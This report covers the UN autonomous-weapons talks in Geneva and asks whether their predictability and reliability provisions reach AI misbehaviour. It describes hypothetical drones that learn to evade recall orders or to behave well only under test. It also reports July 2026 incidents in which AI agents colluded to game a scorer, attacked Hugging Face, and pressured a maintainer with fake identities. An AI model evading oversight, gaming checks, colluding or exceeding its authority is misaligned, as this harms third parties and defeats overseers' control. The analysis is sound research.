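# Predictability and reliability rules in the UN autonomous weapons talks, and whether they cover loss of control over AI

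## The Geneva talks and the text adopted in September 2026

An autonomous weapon is a weapon system that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention in those tasks. States have discussed such weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 states parties. On 4 September 2026 an expert group open to all parties adopted a set of elements for a possible instrument. In November the parties gave themselves two more years to work on the instrument but did not settle whether it would be binding.

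Many military drones are not autonomous weapons, because a remote pilot chooses the target and fires. The difficulty with autonomous weapons, as Anews explained in *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), is that the person who activates one may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where. Some autonomous weapons use no artificial intelligence. The behaviour of those that do can become harder to predict or explain.

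### The convention and its consensus rule

The CCW exists to prohibit or restrict conventional weapons that cause excessive suffering or have indiscriminate effects. Almost all its rules about particular weapons are in five protocols, which deal with fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby-traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and unexploded munitions left behind by war. A state that joins must accept at least two protocols, and each protocol binds only the states that have consented to it. A treaty rule on autonomous weapons under the CCW would therefore most naturally be a sixth protocol. Diplomats argue over the words "protocol" and "instrument" because a protocol binds the states that accept it, whereas an instrument could also be a declaration or a set of voluntary guidelines.

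The parties decide by consensus, which in practice means that a single country's opposition can stop a measure, as Khaama Press noted in its account of the November conference. According to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report that relays the Guardian, this threshold is why the CCW has adopted no new weapons law in thirty years. The thirty-year claim is correct only if one excludes the 2003 protocol on leftover munitions, which is mostly about clearing them up. States that wanted to ban cluster munitions concluded a separate treaty outside the CCW in 2008.

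The CCW adopts texts by consensus, so a provision may be missing because at least one state refused it. Its absence does not show that the other states thought it wrong or unnecessary.

### The basic rules of the law of war

The law of war, or international humanitarian law, binds those who fight in an armed conflict. It applies to autonomous weapons with or without a new protocol, and most of the argument in Geneva is about four of its rules.

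Distinction requires the parties to a conflict to attack only combatants and military objectives, so a gun crew may shell an ammunition depot but not the market next to it. Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target when the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. A commander may not bring down an inhabited apartment block to kill one sentry on the roof. The rule of precautions in attack requires those who plan an attack to do what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians. A pilot who can wait for a bus to clear a bridge without losing the target must wait. The ban on indiscriminate weapons concerns the weapon itself more than any one attack. It prohibits weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires. A typical example is a long-range rocket so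 inaccurate that its crew can aim only at a whole city.

Distinction, proportionality and precautions govern what people do, and compliance depends largely on what those people expected, or could feasibly have found out, at the time. None of the four rules imposes obligations on a machine. A summary that the expert group's chair issued after the 2020 sessions included, among the points on which states might agree, that the law imposes obligations on states, parties to conflict and individuals, "not machines", in the wording given by Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), told WUWM for *Killer robots* (2026) that the commander remains accountable because nobody can hold a machine accountable for a violation. Few delegations would dispute that, but it means that when an autonomous weapon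 does harm, a lawyer has to look for a fault in someone's conduct or in the weapon as an object.

### From the first meetings to the September report

In 2013 the parties asked their chairperson to convene an informal meeting of experts on autonomous weapons. Experts met in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and at the end of 2016 the convention's Fifth Review Conference replaced these meetings with a standing forum, the Group of Governmental Experts (the expert group). States outside the CCW, international organisations and campaign groups may attend its sessions but do not take part in its consensus decisions.

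The group first found common ground in a set of guiding principles, which it drew up in 2018 and extended in 2019, when the parties endorsed them. They affirm that the law of war still applies and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use a weapon. Under the principle added in 2019, the interaction between human and machine should ensure that any use of the weapon complies with the law. The group's 2019 report also applied the ban on indiscriminate weapons directly to autonomous ones. Nobody may use an autonomous weapon that is inherently indiscriminate, that by its nature causes unnecessary suffering, or that is "otherwise incapable of being used in accordance with" the law of war, as Digital Watch records it. Progress then slowed. The group finished its 2020 work without a substantive report, and in 2021 it could not agree on how to reflect its deliberations. The options under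 discussion ranged from a treaty to a political declaration to doing nothing, on the view that existing law was clear enough.

The wording of a new mandate got the talks moving again. The parties agreed to it in November 2023, when they extended the group's work, according to the CCW Meeting of the High Contracting Parties' *Final report* (2025). A briefing from the Permanent Representation of the Netherlands, *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, describes the terms as a "carefully crafted formula". The group was to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", and to report to the Seventh Review Conference at the end of 2026. Because this left the nature of the instrument open, states that wanted a treaty could regard the elements as its first draft, while those that did not could take part without conceding anything.

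The group met formally for thirty days under its 2023 mandate, ten in each year from 2024 to 2026. At the second session of 2024, its chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, presented a "rolling text", a draft of the elements that he revised as positions moved. It guided the group's work from then on. In den Bosch also held informal consultations between the sessions. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) describes one at which he took observers through his latest changes online. All the wording remained provisional. The December 2025 version, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), opens with the caveat that nothing has reached consensus until everything has, so a paragraph could still be dropped in the last week after two years of drafting.

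The 2026 sessions page of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a draft report circulated on 7 July (the July draft) and a revision circulated on 3 September, the day before the talks were due to end. On the final evening the chair suspended the meeting, "stopped the clock" and asked delegates to return at half past seven, according to the UN's unofficial speech-recognition transcript of the session. Because the clock was stopped, the report counts as adopted on 4 September, the date given in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), although Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) places the end of the meeting in the early hours of 5 September.

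The Dutch foreign minister then announced that 128 states had reached consensus, as The Express Tribune reported in *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). That is the convention's entire membership. Consensus includes every party that raises no objection, so the figure does not show how many states actively supported the text.

### What the adopted elements contain, and their legal weight

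The chair presented the report the following week to the committee preparing the Review Conference. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another speech-recognition transcript, records his outline. The elements begin by characterising the weapons concerned according to what a system can do rather than what its designers intended it for. They then affirm that the law of war applies and attach prohibitions and regulations. Diplomats call this the two-tier approach, which prohibits some autonomous weapons or uses outright and regulates the rest.

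The text next requires human judgement and control, and describes how people exercise them and which measures support them. It then sets out a broad range of measures to reduce risk across the weapon's life cycle. According to the chair, these measures are based on a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of a weapon in different circumstances "can be understood". The last part covers responsibility and accountability.

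The final text dropped the drafts' references to design and development, to ethical considerations, and to predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. It also covers only the law of war, while earlier wording covered all international law. According to Human Rights Watch, Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening widely supported provisions. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty and had reason to be disappointed, but Austria's delegation gave the preparatory committee a similar account. It said that important paragraphs had been deleted and that "a few delegations", which it did not name, had introduced partly fundamental changes at the last minute.

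If that account of the cuts is right, the four requirements now appear only in drafts, such as the one from July. The adopted text may still cover some of their substance in other words, most likely in its demand that people can understand a weapon's anticipated effects.

The adopted elements are not legally binding. The group recommended that the Review Conference "consider and endorse" them, without prejudice to the result of future discussions, and even an endorsement on those terms would not make them a treaty. Still, a government or court might later cite a text that no party blocked as evidence of how states understand existing law. Before joining the consensus, Türkiye declared that the elements create no new obligations and alter no existing ones. It reads the word "must" in the text as restating duties a state already has. This matters because Türkiye is not a party to the First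 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, the 1977 treaty that sets out many of the rules on attacks. Türkiye also refused to treat these passages as proof of customary law binding on everyone, and it denied that the references to human control require constant direct control of a weapon.

This is one state's reading. The transcript shows that no delegation responded to it when the chair invited further comments, though at that hour delegates may only have wanted to finish.

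### The Review Conference of November 2026

Going into November, supporters of a treaty had a majority of CCW members behind them, by Human Rights Watch's count. After the September session, it counted 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations, 70 of them parties to the CCW. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, and Khaama Press, drawing on Reuters, reported that around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon. The ICRC wanted such rules drafted within a year. By its count, 163 states had supported a resolution calling for the negotiation of an instrument in a UN General Assembly committee in October.

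The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Russia had told the preparatory committee in September that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. Other states' positions are less clear. Antena 3 counts the European and NATO states, China and Iran as supportive of a new protocol or at least open to one, but in the same report it lists Britain, France, Germany and Türkiye among the countries that opposed a binding law and preferred a voluntary agreement. Perhaps some of them were willing to discuss a protocol that they did not want. Türkiye had said in September that the group's work should not serve as a step towards a binding instrument.

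Russia objected to the agenda when the conference opened on Monday, and WUWM reports that the United States then proposed five years of talks on non-binding guidelines. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed. Early in the week, a clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, all its operative parts were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed wording, and "consider and formulate", the verbs of the 2023 mandate, had been added as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday the draft changed from a "framework protocol" to a protocol, and then to an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two on Saturday morning, 21 November, the text on screen was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".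 Russia reportedly objected to both the verb and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions, and both had been removed by half past three.

The mandate left for 2027 and 2028 was to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". This goes a little further than the 2023 formula, which asked only for elements. Anews reported after the close that the expert group is also to recommend the instrument's legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said that the path to a binding instrument was "still open". Løvold is more pessimistic, pointing out that either Russia or the United States can veto any later move towards binding rules. Both descriptions are accurate. Consensus already gave those two states a veto before November, and the new mandate did not remove it.

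The expert group had recommended that the conference endorse the elements adopted in September. Accounts of the outcome give little detail on this, and neither Løvold nor Anews reports an endorsement, so the elements can safely be treated only as the group's own conclusions.

It is also uncertain how closely the new mandate ties the work to existing law. Thursday's draft contained a heavily qualified sentence under which the future text would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law, adding new rules only "where necessary", and Friday's version kept the idea. The passages Løvold quotes from the final mandate do not mention existing law in this way. But Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference's Swiss president later made the connection, saying the next two years would clarify which weapons the law of war can prohibit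 and which it leaves open to regulation. The difference matters because an instrument that only codifies the law of war would reach no further than that law already does, whereas one that adds rules could deal with cases it handles badly.

A learned system is software whose behaviour comes from training rather than hand-written rules. If such a system competently does something nobody wanted, could the provisions drafted in Geneva cover it, or does the law of war treat every such case as an operator's error or a weapon's malfunction?

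## Operator error, malfunction and misbehaviour by a learned system

When a weapon harms someone it should not have harmed, the usual explanation is operator error or malfunction. In operator error, a person gives a wrong order, chooses a wrong setting or makes a wrong judgement while the system works as designed. In a malfunction, a part or program fails to do what its designers built it to do. Learned systems can also fail by misbehaviour, in which the software competently pursues something other than what its makers and users intended.

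Misbehaviour, in this sense, differs from other failures in that the system acts competently. A drone misbehaves when it navigates well, recognises vehicles reliably and uses both skills to bring about a result nobody asked for. A crash into a hillside by a drone that has lost its bearings does not count as misbehaviour.

Calling a failure operator error or malfunction presupposes that everyone knows what the system's design is. That is mostly true of hand-written software, because engineers specify what the program should do and can compare its behaviour with the specification. For a learned system, engineers write a training procedure and a measure of success, and the behaviour emerges from training. A system that scores well in an unwelcome way is working as designed if the design is the procedure and the measure, but defective if the design is whatever the engineers had in mind. Inspecting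 the system cannot settle which description is right.

Harm caused by a badly chosen measure of success could be classed as human error, but the mistake is an engineer's, perhaps made years before the mission, and the operator may have done everything correctly. A technician who checked the trained system's parts would find no fault.

Specialists draw the line between malfunction and misbehaviour in different places. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, treat misalignment, roughly what this report calls misbehaviour, as one type of malfunction, and call the rest "pure malfunctions". Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) take the opposite emphasis in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, which applies a hazard-analysis method from safety-critical industries to AI. They observe that traditional methods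 work best when analysts can trace a failure to a broken component, but a system containing AI can become hazardous while every component behaves exactly as intended. Their view is more useful here because the word "malfunction" leads investigators to look for a broken part, and in a case of misbehaviour there may not be one.

### The patrol drone and six ways it can go wrong

In a hypothetical case, an army trains an armed patrol drone by reinforcement learning, in which software tries out actions, usually in simulation, receives a numerical reward for the results and gradually shifts towards actions that score well. The operator sends the drone to find and strike radar vehicles in a set area for two hours, and can recall it by radio at any time.

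Suppose the drone destroys the wrong vehicle because of operator error. The operator swaps two digits when entering the area, and the drone patrols a valley where the only radar vehicle belongs to a weather service. It finds the vehicle and destroys it, as ordered. The operator could have known beforehand what would happen, and so could anyone who compared her entry with the map.

In a case of plain malfunction, the area is correct, but a sensor fails in flight, so the drone misjudges its own position and its missile lands on a farm. Nobody could have known that this sensor would fail that afternoon, though the manufacturer probably knew how often such sensors fail, and a maintenance crew might have noticed wear.

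Then it snows. The simulation contained only desert and scrub, and the drone mistakes a fuel tanker for a radar vehicle. The operator made no error, and the drone is still looking for radar vehicles, but it is bad at recognising them in snow. The developers knew what their training data contained and the operator knew the weather, but it is quite possible that no one knew both. Malfunction is the closest of the three labels, although no part has broken.

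The recall case differs because the fault lies in the training reward. In simulation, each recall ended a mission early, so the drone lost the reward for targets it would otherwise have hit. Training therefore favoured flight paths on which recall orders seldom got through. A commander then learns that refugees have entered the area and orders the drone home. The drone is flying behind a ridge, out of radio contact, as it often does, and it strikes a genuine radar vehicle with refugees standing around it. Navigation and recognition both worked. The designers could have discovered the fault by checking whether recalls reached the drone less often as training went on. The operator had little chance of knowing, because she would have seen a gap in radio contact, which is an ordinary event.

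A drone that behaves differently when it detects a test is a worse problem for its designers. It returns whenever it is recalled on the proving ground, but not over the front line. In this case the designers did check how it responds to recalls, and the results were reassuring. To discover the problem, they would have needed a test that the software could not tell from real use, or some way of examining its inner workings.

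The last case involves no weapon. Staff at headquarters use an AI planning assistant to schedule patrols, and it is authorised to read data and propose changes. To finish a schedule, the assistant uses another unit's account to alter that unit's flight plans. An officer notices the next morning, before any shots are fired. Whoever set up the assistant could have foreseen this possibility, because they decided which accounts it could reach. The December 2025 draft by the CCW GGE on LAWS, the expert group in Geneva, has a paragraph on measures to "mitigate the risk of unintended engagements". That wording does not cover this case, because an engagement is an attack on a target and the assistant did not attack anything.

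The operator could have prevented the strike on the weather vehicle by reading her screen again. In the recall case only the designers could have known, and in the test case perhaps nobody could have. Any rule based on what the user of a weapon could have foreseen will therefore be less useful in those two cases than in the others.

### How training produces misbehaviour

The recall case is an example of reward misspecification, in which the reward measures something other than what the designers care about. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence published in February 2026, describes an experiment in which trainers rewarded AI systems for answers that human evaluators judged correct. The systems became better at convincing the evaluators but no better at answering correctly, because the reward measured persuasion. A related problem is reward hacking, in which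 a model finds a shortcut that scores well without doing the intended job. Early evidence in the report suggests that more capable systems are more likely to find such shortcuts, so making a drone more capable would not necessarily make it safer.

Even when the reward is correct, a system may learn a goal that matches it in training but departs from it in new conditions. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave what they describe as the first empirical demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They trained software to play a simple video game in which the only reward was 10 points for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the software still dodged obstacles and enemies skilfully, but it generally ignored the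 coin and ran to the end. In training, going right had earned the same score as getting the coin, and it was apparently easier to learn.

In another of their experiments, software was rewarded in training for reaching a yellow line somewhere in a maze. When the researchers then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. The training had not established whether colour or shape mattered. In a third game, the software was rewarded for opening chests, which required keys. Software trained where keys were scarce kept collecting them where they were plentiful, including keys it did not need, before opening the remaining chests.

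Langosco and colleagues also give a formal definition that separates this kind of failure from incompetence. Let τ stand for the record of what a system does in one run. They compare two probabilities: p_agt(τ), the probability of that record if the system is pursuing some reward or other, and p_dev(τ), its probability if the system is a mere device with no goal. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the system earns little of the intended reward in new conditions and yet, on average,

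p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ).

In other words, the system fails by the designers' measure, but it looks more like it is pursuing a different goal than acting without one. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) adds the condition that the system must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. The patrol drone that ignores recalls meets that condition because it can still fly home. Langosco and colleagues could check their definition in a small artificial world, but they concede that one natural way of calculating the first probability is intractable in practice. Anyone investigating a real drone would have to rely on judgement.

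That judgement would be hardest in the tanker case. Perhaps every long vehicle parked on high ground in the simulation was a radar vehicle, and the drone learned to strike long vehicles on high ground. It would then have attacked the tanker because it was skilfully pursuing the wrong goal, not because it failed to recognise the vehicle, and the wreckage would look the same in either case. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the two are hard to tell apart in supervised learning, where software learns from labelled examples such as photographs. This may not matter much in practice, because more varied training could help with both. In the coin game, placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly improved the results.

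The distinction matters more when developers try to fix a problem by improving the system generally. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers software that plans ahead using an internal model of how its surroundings respond. A more accurate model should reduce incompetence. But if the software plans towards a distorted reward, the same improvement can increase misbehaviour by making it better at pursuing the wrong goal. Likewise, a patrol drone with a finer model of the terrain would get lost less often but also be better at finding ridges that block a recall signal.

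Language models, the systems behind chatbots, have sometimes behaved differently when they were being tested. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models now regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests, and in some experiments they scored lower than usual after being told that high scores would lead to restrictions. Unlike these models, a drone's software would not need to reason about tests in words to behave this way. If engineers penalised ignored recalls only in the training runs they monitored, the software could learn to obey recalls only when it detected a cue that marked those runs.

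Researchers have observed all three mechanisms, but in games, simulations and language models. The idea that an armed drone would learn to evade recalls, or to obey them only on a test range, is conjecture, though reasonable. Langosco and colleagues say goal misgeneralisation requires training varied enough to produce robust skills, and a simpler goal that correlates with the intended one in training but not later. They call these assumptions "quite weak". A drone trained for real battlefields would probably meet both, though that would not make the failure certain.

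### The 2023 story of a drone that attacked its operator

A widely shared account of a weapon misbehaving in this way described a simulation that never took place. PolitiFact's *US Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation* recounts that Colonel Tucker Hamilton, head of AI test and operations at the US Air Force, gave the account at a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in London in 2023. He described an AI-controlled drone that hunted for surface-to-air missile sites to destroy, while a human operator had the final say over each strike. In his account, training had reinforced destroying the sites, so the drone attacked the operator when it received a "no-go". After it was trained not to kill the operator, it destroyed the communication tower that the operator was using.

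News of the talk spread quickly, and on 2 June the society added a correction to its website. According to the correction, quoted in Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*, Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke", and the simulation was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. The War Zone's *Artificial intelligence enabled drone went full Terminator in Air Force test* includes the correction as an update below its original account. Hamilton told the society, "We've never run that experiment, nor would we need to". He thought the outcome was plausible without it.

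The story is therefore not evidence of how any drone has behaved. It is a sound illustration of reward misspecification, and its second half fairly points out that trying to fix the reward by penalising one unwanted route to it leaves the other routes open. But a thought experiment assumes the behaviour it illustrates, so it cannot show how often training would produce such a drone or whether ordinary testing would catch it.

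### General-purpose agents in July 2026

Two incidents in July 2026 are better evidence that competent software can exceed its authority without anyone telling it to. Both involved general-purpose AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out long tasks. The agents were not weapons, and nobody had trained them to choose targets in war.

The larger incident began at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, during a test of hacking skill. Each agent, supposedly isolated from the others, had to exploit a flaw in a practice program and retrieve a piece of data as proof. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what followed. METR, which evaluates AI systems, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research and had access to about 1,300 records of individual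 agents' actions and written reasoning. Roughly 1,200 agents found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Much of this traffic concerned ways to trick the automatic scorer into passing tasks the agents could not legitimately solve.

About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR concluded that they were mainly looking for clues about how the scorer worked, rather than answers to their tasks. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 per cent quickly joined in. In their written reasoning, they acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but justified it as useful to the other agents. The scorer did not contain the check they hoped to defeat.

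Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was under way. The model chiefly responsible was an internal research prototype that the company never meant to release, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. In a summary published under the same title as METR's report, Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026) attributes roughly 5 per cent of the activity to another model, GPT-5.6 Sol. He adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans; their attempts at concealment were aimed at the scorer.

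METR's investigation does not cover how the behaviour arose in training, which is the question that matters most for the patrol drone. OpenAI decided which dates the investigation covered and could redact non-public information, although METR took no payment and states that no redaction affected its important conclusions. The investigators had six days on site and far more text than they could read, so they used AI agents for much of the analysis, and they describe these agents as often unreliable. The broad totals are probably sound, but the finer classifications of motive deserve more caution.

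Later that month the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a comparison of two simulated computer networks, in which seven models attempted hacking challenges over 122 runs. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about a fifth), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

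In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm. The agents used access that people had given them. They did not break out of their test environment, as Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* also stressed.

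AISI's account of the causes shows how the three kinds of failure can combine. In a number of runs, human error in the instructions led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the permitted scope. AISI also admits that it had judged open internet access to be an acceptable risk and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Yet some agents behaved in the same way even when they had all the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended. Human mistakes made the misbehaviour more likely and gave the agents more opportunity for it, but they do not fully explain it. AISI calls its evidence mixed on how far the agents treated the people they contacted as part of a fictional exercise.

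These incidents are at most weak evidence about the patrol drone. They resemble the planning assistant much more closely, since both involve general-purpose software that used its legitimate network access for something its users had not authorised.

### Brief and lasting loss of control

Whether any of this amounts to loss of control depends on the definition. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, loss of control means that one or more general-purpose AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control", and that regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The report distinguishes such scenarios from present-day systems that behave in unintended ways. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the same definition because that definition limits the subject to catastrophic or existential risks. The paper bases its response plans on whether regaining control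 is "extremely costly" or "impossible".

A patrol drone that evades a recall falls short of this in two ways. It is not a general-purpose system, and people regain control of it when it runs out of fuel, if not before. The operator's loss of control is brief and local, however much harm the drone does in the meantime. Stix and colleagues grade events by severity as well as persistence, from "deviation" through "bounded" to "strict" loss of control, and reserve "strict" for outcomes such as human extinction. Because they set the upper limit of a deviation at the economic damage that US agencies associate with a national-level event, even the strike among the refugees might count as a deviation. The scale suits planning for national emergencies but is much too coarse for the law of war, which can treat one attack on one family as a violation.

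The July incidents were also temporary. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, two days after the attack began in earnest, although the agents continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after that date. AISI stopped its runs within an hour of the alert, but the unsanctioned activity had started three days earlier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, judged that agents could not yet operate autonomously for as long as a lasting loss of control would require. That judgement looks less secure now that hundreds of agents have kept up a joint effort for several days. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, from August, still says that the evidence is about component capabilities and does not prove that current systems could cause a full loss of control.

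Diplomats and AI researchers may also misunderstand each other over the phrase "loss of control". Stix and colleagues found that in the defence sector it can refer to an adversary taking over an autonomous or nuclear weapon, to lost or stolen information, or to interference with command and control. A delegation could support measures against loss of control with only hijacking in mind. Some AI definitions, however, are very broad. The definition in a bill introduced by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal includes any system that operates beyond the scope its designers or operators intended, which would cover both the planning assistant and the drone.

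Of the six cases, the planning assistant could most easily develop into a lasting loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the danger depends on a system's capabilities, whether it tends to use them against its overseers, and where people deploy it, including the access and permissions they grant. Unlike a drone, which has to land, a general-purpose assistant on a military network could keep running. It might also reach many other systems, including ones that direct weapons, even though it is not a weapon itself.

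## How four requirements entered the text, and what states take them to mean

A patrol drone that has learned to avoid recall orders does something its operator had little chance of foreseeing and its designers might struggle to explain. The Geneva drafts come closest to dealing with such a weapon in four requirements: predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. Roughly, people should be able to foresee what the weapon will do, it should behave that way consistently, records should let investigators reconstruct what happened, and someone should be able to understand why. States never agreed on more exact definitions. Some did not want the words in the text at all, and the words had apparently gone by the end of the talks.

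Most public information about the dispute comes from the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another set of speech-recognition transcripts. Quotations from it may contain small errors, and delegates sometimes used different paragraph numbers for the same passage.

### The wording from 2023 to September 2026

The argument about how predictable a weapon has to be predates the 2026 drafts. In September 2026 France asked for a qualifier such as "adequately" or "sufficiently", and said it had taken the wording from the expert group's 2023 report. After that report, the chair's rolling text included the four requirements, but the version of 18 December 2025 left them out. At the March 2026 session, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots was also unhappy with the legal status of the measures that remained. In its statement *Box IV* (2026), it asked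 the chair to delete the phrase "in addition to their legal obligations" from the opening of the rolling text's fourth part, because it wanted states to negotiate the text into a binding treaty.

The four words returned on 5 June 2026, in a new version of the rolling text. The July draft contains the same wording because the chair incorporated the June text into it, as he explained when he opened the final session on 31 August. On 11 August he circulated "additional suggestions", which he described as a basis for discussion and not a revision of the draft. Delegates spent much of the last week debating these suggestions. The relevant passage is paragraph 39(c) in the July draft and paragraph 40(c) in the suggestions.

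The August wording can be reconstructed from the amendments that France and Israel read aloud. Under that wording, states should ensure that autonomous weapons identify, select and engage targets in a predictable and reliable manner, and that "their functioning and effects" are predictable, explainable and traceable. The table shows how the passage changed.

| Text | Paragraph | Requirements included | Qualifier |
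|---|---|---|---|
| July draft (text of 5 June) | 39(c) | All four | "Adequately", for predictable and reliable |
| Chair's suggestions of 11 August | 40(c) | All four, with predictability extended to effects | None |
| Revised draft of 3 September | 39(c) | Reliable, predictable, traceable | "Adequately", for reliable only |
| Elements adopted on 4 September | None | None, by Human Rights Watch's account | None |

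The chair had made two changes in August. He removed "adequate" because some delegations found it ambiguous, and he extended the predictability requirement from a weapon's operation to its effects. He said the earlier text had left out effects through an inconsistency. The extension matters because a weapon can operate exactly as expected and still have effects nobody expected. If the patrol drone always fires one missile at any radar vehicle it finds, its operation is predictable, but its effects also depend on who is standing next to the vehicle.

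### The complaint that nobody had defined the words

Russia told the meeting on 2 September that it still did not understand what predictability, traceability and explainability meant or how states would apply them in practice. It offered to work on definitions, either within the paragraph or separately, but said that even mentioning the concepts without definitions would be a problem. Its complaint did not include reliability.

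India was willing to work on "predictable" and "reliable", with some rewording, because it accepted that human judgement depends on a weapon performing as anticipated. It had reservations about "explainable" and "traceable", which it said were not terms from the law of war and had no common interpretation. It also did not know what the two terms would require of weapon designers. Israel objected to the same two words on similar grounds and proposed keeping only a requirement that the weapons operate in a "sufficiently predictable and reliable manner".

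The United Arab Emirates supported an "appropriate level" of predictability and reliability, but also listed predictability among the concepts that still lacked an agreed technical or legal definition. It could support the requirement without an agreed definition because it did not want the text to turn any of these terms into an absolute or uniform technical standard. Its own test was whether the people in charge understood a system well enough to make informed decisions.

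The complaint about definitions was fair, at least for traceability. In the afternoon session of 2 September, the United Kingdom said that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" had no distinct legal meaning, although engineers use them widely. It explained that traceability generally means reconstructing a system's life cycle, the origins of its data and the logic behind its outputs, rather than tracing a weapon back to the person who must answer for it. The United Kingdom therefore thought the text would be clearer if it referred only to explainability.

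Other delegations did connect traceability with accountability. Brazil called traceability and explainability fundamental to accountability. India, despite its reservations about "traceable", wanted states to ensure "proper tracing and record keeping" of the weapons themselves, so that they would not end up with terrorists. A patrol drone with a serial number and a complete custody record would satisfy that proposal, but the record would not show why the drone had flown behind a ridge.

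Norway gave the strongest answer to Russia. It argued that nobody can settle every interpretation of a concept, and that the group was writing elements for later work rather than the instrument. Ireland added that the four concepts were well known across several disciplines, and wanted them in the text so that "our successors can carry them forward". These replies justify defining the concepts later, but they do not define them. Ireland's point is also weaker for traceability, since the British explanation shows that some diplomats did not have the engineering meaning in mind.

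### How much predictability is enough

A second group of states accepted the requirements but wanted the qualifier restored. Türkiye argued that absolute predictability "is not a realistic technical standard for learning systems", and that the August wording could be read literally as a guarantee that nobody can give for any complex system. France said total explainability "may not always be possible or necessary" for weapons that use machine learning, and proposed adding "adequately" before "predictable, explainable and traceable". Singapore and Japan supported the French idea, and the United Kingdom wanted "sufficiently" before "predictable".

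Norway thought the qualifier unnecessary because nobody reading the text in good faith would take it to demand certainty, but it was willing to consider one. Pakistan, one of the firmest defenders of the four requirements, said the next day that it was not seeking absolute predictability either and would look at any qualifier. No state in the debate thought a weapon must be perfectly predictable, so the dispute had little to do with that question.

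The word "adequately" does not specify a level, so each state is left to decide whether its own weapon is adequate. Australia came closest to solving this. It wanted the system to be sufficiently or adequately predictable and explainable "to inform the human judgment" and to ensure that the weapon's functioning and effects comply with the law of war. Adequacy can then be tested against those purposes. A patrol drone whose position is uncertain by several hundred metres might be predictable enough over empty desert but far too unpredictable beside a village. Without a stated purpose, a ministry could call the same drone adequate in both places.

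Israel argued for a qualifier on legal rather than technical grounds, saying that a requirement for predictable effects might suggest a degree of certainty that the law of war does not require. Israel is right about certainty, because legality depends on what attackers expected or could feasibly have found out. But this does not mean that predictability is legally irrelevant. Switzerland asked how anyone could comply with the law, for instance when assessing collateral damage, without being able to predict a system's effects.

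### Objections from the United States and China

The United States objected mainly to the paragraph's opening clause, under which states should ensure that people understand the weapons' capabilities and limitations, and less to the missing definitions. It said there should be no "abstract requirement to understand the weapon system" because the law of war contains no such norm. It was open to some of the terms if the text explained how they related to distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack.

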